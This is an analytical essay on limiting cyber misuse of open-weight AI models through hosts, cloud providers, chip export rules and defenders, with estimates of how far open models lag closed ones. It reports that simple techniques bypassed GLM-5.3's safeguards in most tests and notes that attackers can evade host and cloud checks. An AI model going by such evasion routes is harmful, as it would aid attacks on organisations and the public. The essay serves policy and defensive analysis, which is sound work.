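As far as its contracts allow, a hosting provider can scan requests, check identities and close accounts, much as the developer of a hosted model can. Its filters matter because the model's own refusals may be weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but their result agrees with CAISI's for GLM-5.2.

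Each host protects only its own service. If ten hosts each handle a tenth of a model's ordinary use and nine of them install a good filter, the filters cover 90% of that use, but an attacker only has to find the tenth host. Customers of the other nine give up some privacy, and the filters will block some security staff from doing legitimate work.

How much a host can prevent depends on how hard the model is to run without one. To answer at a useful speed, a computer needs to hold all the weights in fast memory. A billion parameters stored at 8 bits each take up about one gigabyte (GB), or half that if compressed to 4 bits. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), has 1.1 trillion parameters. It uses about 55 billion of them for each word or part of a word, which saves computation but not memory, because the next word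 may need different ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz.

The table adds a fifth to the size of the weights to allow memory for the text the model is processing. Hardware is given in H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | H100s at 8 bits | H100s at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | About 20 billion | 24 GB | 1 | 1, or a good laptop |
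| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 904 GB | 12 | 6 |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1,320 GB | 17 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 3,360 GB | 42 | 21 |

These are rough minimums, and newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be needed. But they show why hosting providers matter more for large models. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, running Ergo at 8 bits costs $51 an hour, even if one person asks one question. A host that shares the same chips among 200 customers can charge each of them about 26 cents an hour. Most people will therefore use a host, where somebody could notice misuse, while someone whose laptop runs gpt-oss-20b has no reason to use one.

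Falling costs weaken this barrier. Compressing Ergo to 4 bits cuts the invented bill from $51 to $27 an hour, though compression usually loses some quality. Chips are also getting cheaper, and developers are fitting more ability into smaller models. Hosts already charge little. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt to break into a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that by December each successful simulated attack with the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. A criminal refused by every host would pay more than that to rent chips for a day, but a serious one could easily afford it. Refusals by hosts therefore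 mainly hinder people with little money or skill.

Some of the pressure on hosts concerns a model's country of origin more than its potential for misuse. Lawfare describes a dispute in Washington that includes talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. A rule based on origin would be simple to enforce, but a host could comply by dropping a harmless Chinese model while still offering a dangerous American one without any filter.

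### Cloud companies and chip suppliers

People who want to run their own copy can rent the chips from a cloud company. The company knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but normally not which model they run or what they ask it. It can close an account, or ask customers who rent more than a certain number of chips to prove their identity and state their purpose.

Such checks work better against retraining a model than against running one. Fully retraining a trillion-parameter model takes many chips for a long time, and few customers rent that much. Someone who rents 17 chips to run Ergo looks like thousands of ordinary customers. The cloud company could find out more by inspecting what runs on its machines, but hospitals and banks rent them on the understanding that it won't. Attackers can also hide behind front companies and resellers, split the work among several clouds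 or buy their own hardware.

A chip supplier can act earlier, by refusing to sell to a large buyer, but the chips it has already sold keep working for years without its consent. Its decisions therefore affect which models people can train and run in future much more than what they do with weights that are already public.

### What export controls can and cannot reach

Governments can use export controls to put pressure on some of these suppliers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A file that anyone may download is a poor chokepoint, and US export rules generally exclude technology that is already public. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025 by the Commerce Department's Bureau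 of Industry and Security, restricted exports of model weights, but only for certain advanced closed-weight models. Four months later, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the framework.

Governments can restrict hosted models much more easily than models with public weights. Khawam recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The order worked, but it also cut off American customers, whom it didn't target. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have had almost no effect on copies already downloaded.

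Licensing the download of open models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted the files, which an article in Just Security says would destroy the core of open access. The article also says that export controls do little about domestic misuse.

Chips are a more promising chokepoint because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers their remote use. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not import, and BIS (2026) says the rule should keep companies from getting around existing restrictions this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the details.

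Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers.

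"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it nearly 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The 17 chips needed to run Ergo are 2% of that.

The rule can therefore make it harder for a Chinese company to train its next model or serve millions of customers from abroad, but it doesn't stop anyone from running a copy of an earlier model. The limit applies to the combined chips of data centres networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid it just by dividing the work among linked buildings. But the rule depends on what suppliers know, and a customer can conceal its ownership. The limit covers Chinese companies in general, not just AI laboratories,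 with an exception for commercial recommender systems, which suggest items such as products or videos.

The same rule formally removed the unenforced 2025 control on weights. American policy has thus moved further towards controlling computing power. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) instead proposes abandoning export controls that fail and relying more on the companies that provide access to models. A Lawfare commentary calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead. A control that only slowed a competitor could still be worth having if somebody used the extra time.

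### Product makers and defenders

A company that builds a coding assistant or a medical service on open weights sees what its users ask and what the product does. It can block a user, remove a feature or install a corrected version of the model. Tse and colleagues point out that it may not install the correction. Some companies will hesitate because new weights may behave differently, and a hospital, for example, would have to test its whole system again.

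Customers can ask which model a product contains and require in the contract that its maker install fixes by a set deadline. This protects them against flaws in the product but does little against deliberate misuse of the same weights.

Organisations under attack see only what reaches their own systems, but they don't need to know which model produced an attack to stop it. Once a bank fixes a flaw in its software, the fix works against attackers using open-weight models, hosted models or no model at all. Screening by companies that make DNA also works regardless of which model, if any, a customer used. These measures also inconvenience lawful users by interrupting services, making logins stricter and delaying orders, and attackers can look for an organisation that hasn't taken them.

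Fixing flaws quickly is becoming more important because the fix itself can help an attacker. Firefox's developers publish changes to the browser's code before users receive them as an update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use these changes to find the flaws they fix and attack six recent Firefox releases. In the paper's scenario, a user only has to load a web page for the attacker to read their files and steal saved passwords. The computing cost about $1,000. Developers could respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

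Finding flaws faster helps only while people can keep up with fixing them. In October 2026 so many critical flaws became public at once that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that emergency responders were strained, and reads this as a sign that the system was working. That is plausible, since defenders are better off knowing about a flaw. But attackers also learn where to look from each disclosure, and the organisations with the fewest staff will be the last to respond.

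### How far open-weight models lag

Defenders have more time to prepare if a hosted model shows a dangerous ability well before an open-weight model has it. Researchers have measured this lag in several ways, and their results range from about two to ten months.

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On an index of general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached on 1 September 2026. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by one day each day until somebody publishes better weights, so the result depends heavily on the date of measurement. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months across the whole of 2026 on its own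 index.

The estimated lag between open-weight and closed models is longer for hacking. In October, Barry compared them on an Epoch AI index that covers only hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on the index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

AISI's July estimate that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than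 tasks, and notes that the model may have stalled because it planned poorly rather than because it lacked hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

The choice of tests explains at least part of why open-weight models appear further behind on hacking than in general, since CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. On CAISI's tests, the model matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data.

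All these measures count from the day a closed model became available to the public. Developers may have had the same ability in private for some time before that, as Raschka notes, so the lag behind the most capable existing models may be longer than the figures show. The figures also don't cover biological weapons.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, tested the models on three new simulated networks with better security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public since early November, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. That lag fits AISI's earlier range. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. The lag had stayed about the same, but the models attackers could download had become considerably more capable.

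### What defenders can do with a warning

An assessment of a hosted model can show defenders which kinds of attack to expect next. Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both newer models succeeded in every completed run, with their safeguards against hacking turned off.

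OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. AISI published its result on 1 December, which would leave defenders one to four months to prepare. They had an earlier warning in the summer, when OpenAI said that Astra might be at OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. Defenders lose preparation time each week that a developer or evaluator withholds a warning.

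In the meantime, an organisation can use a hosted model to search its own code for vulnerabilities, through a programme for vetted defenders if necessary. It can also disconnect old machines it cannot repair and practise restoring systems from backups. Preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early, so it makes sense to plan for the short end of the range.

There is some evidence that defenders use the time. Fasano and colleagues report that the trusted organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared in April. The count of flaws comes from Anthropic and covers those found, not those fixed, but defenders probably could not have done this work as safely if everyone had received Mythos Preview at once.

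### What one developer's restraint is worth

Attackers can use the best weights anyone has published, so a developer that withholds its own delays them only if no one else has published something as good. By Raschka's figures for 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The best public weights would have been the same if Amazon had never published Ergo, but the lag would have been 84 days longer if all the Chinese developers had withheld theirs.

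The value of those 84 days depends on how soon defenders learn of a new kind of attack and how quickly they fix vulnerable systems. Suppose they learn of it at the hosted release and fix 15% of the remaining vulnerable systems every month. After three months, 61% of the systems are still vulnerable, and after six months 38%. The longer lag would therefore let them fix nearly another quarter of all the systems before the weights came out. If they learned of the attack only three months after the hosted release, all the systems would still be vulnerable at the end of the shorter lag, and 61% at the end of the longer one.

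This is the main argument against one country giving up open release alone. Another article in Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development probably could not slow Chinese progress and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Based on Raschka's figures, the first claim is right for now, at least for attackers' access to the best weights. That would change if an American company published the most capable open-weight model.

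*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes to change what people publish. The American government would set performance and safety criteria and promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models met them. The money could pay for expensive tests that few publishers of open weights now run. It would not remove the more dangerous models from circulation, though, and lawful users would switch to the safer ones only if these were also good enough and cheap enough. The safety criteria would also have to apply to versions that somebody has deliberately retrained, or the government could end up paying for safeguards that an attacker can remove.
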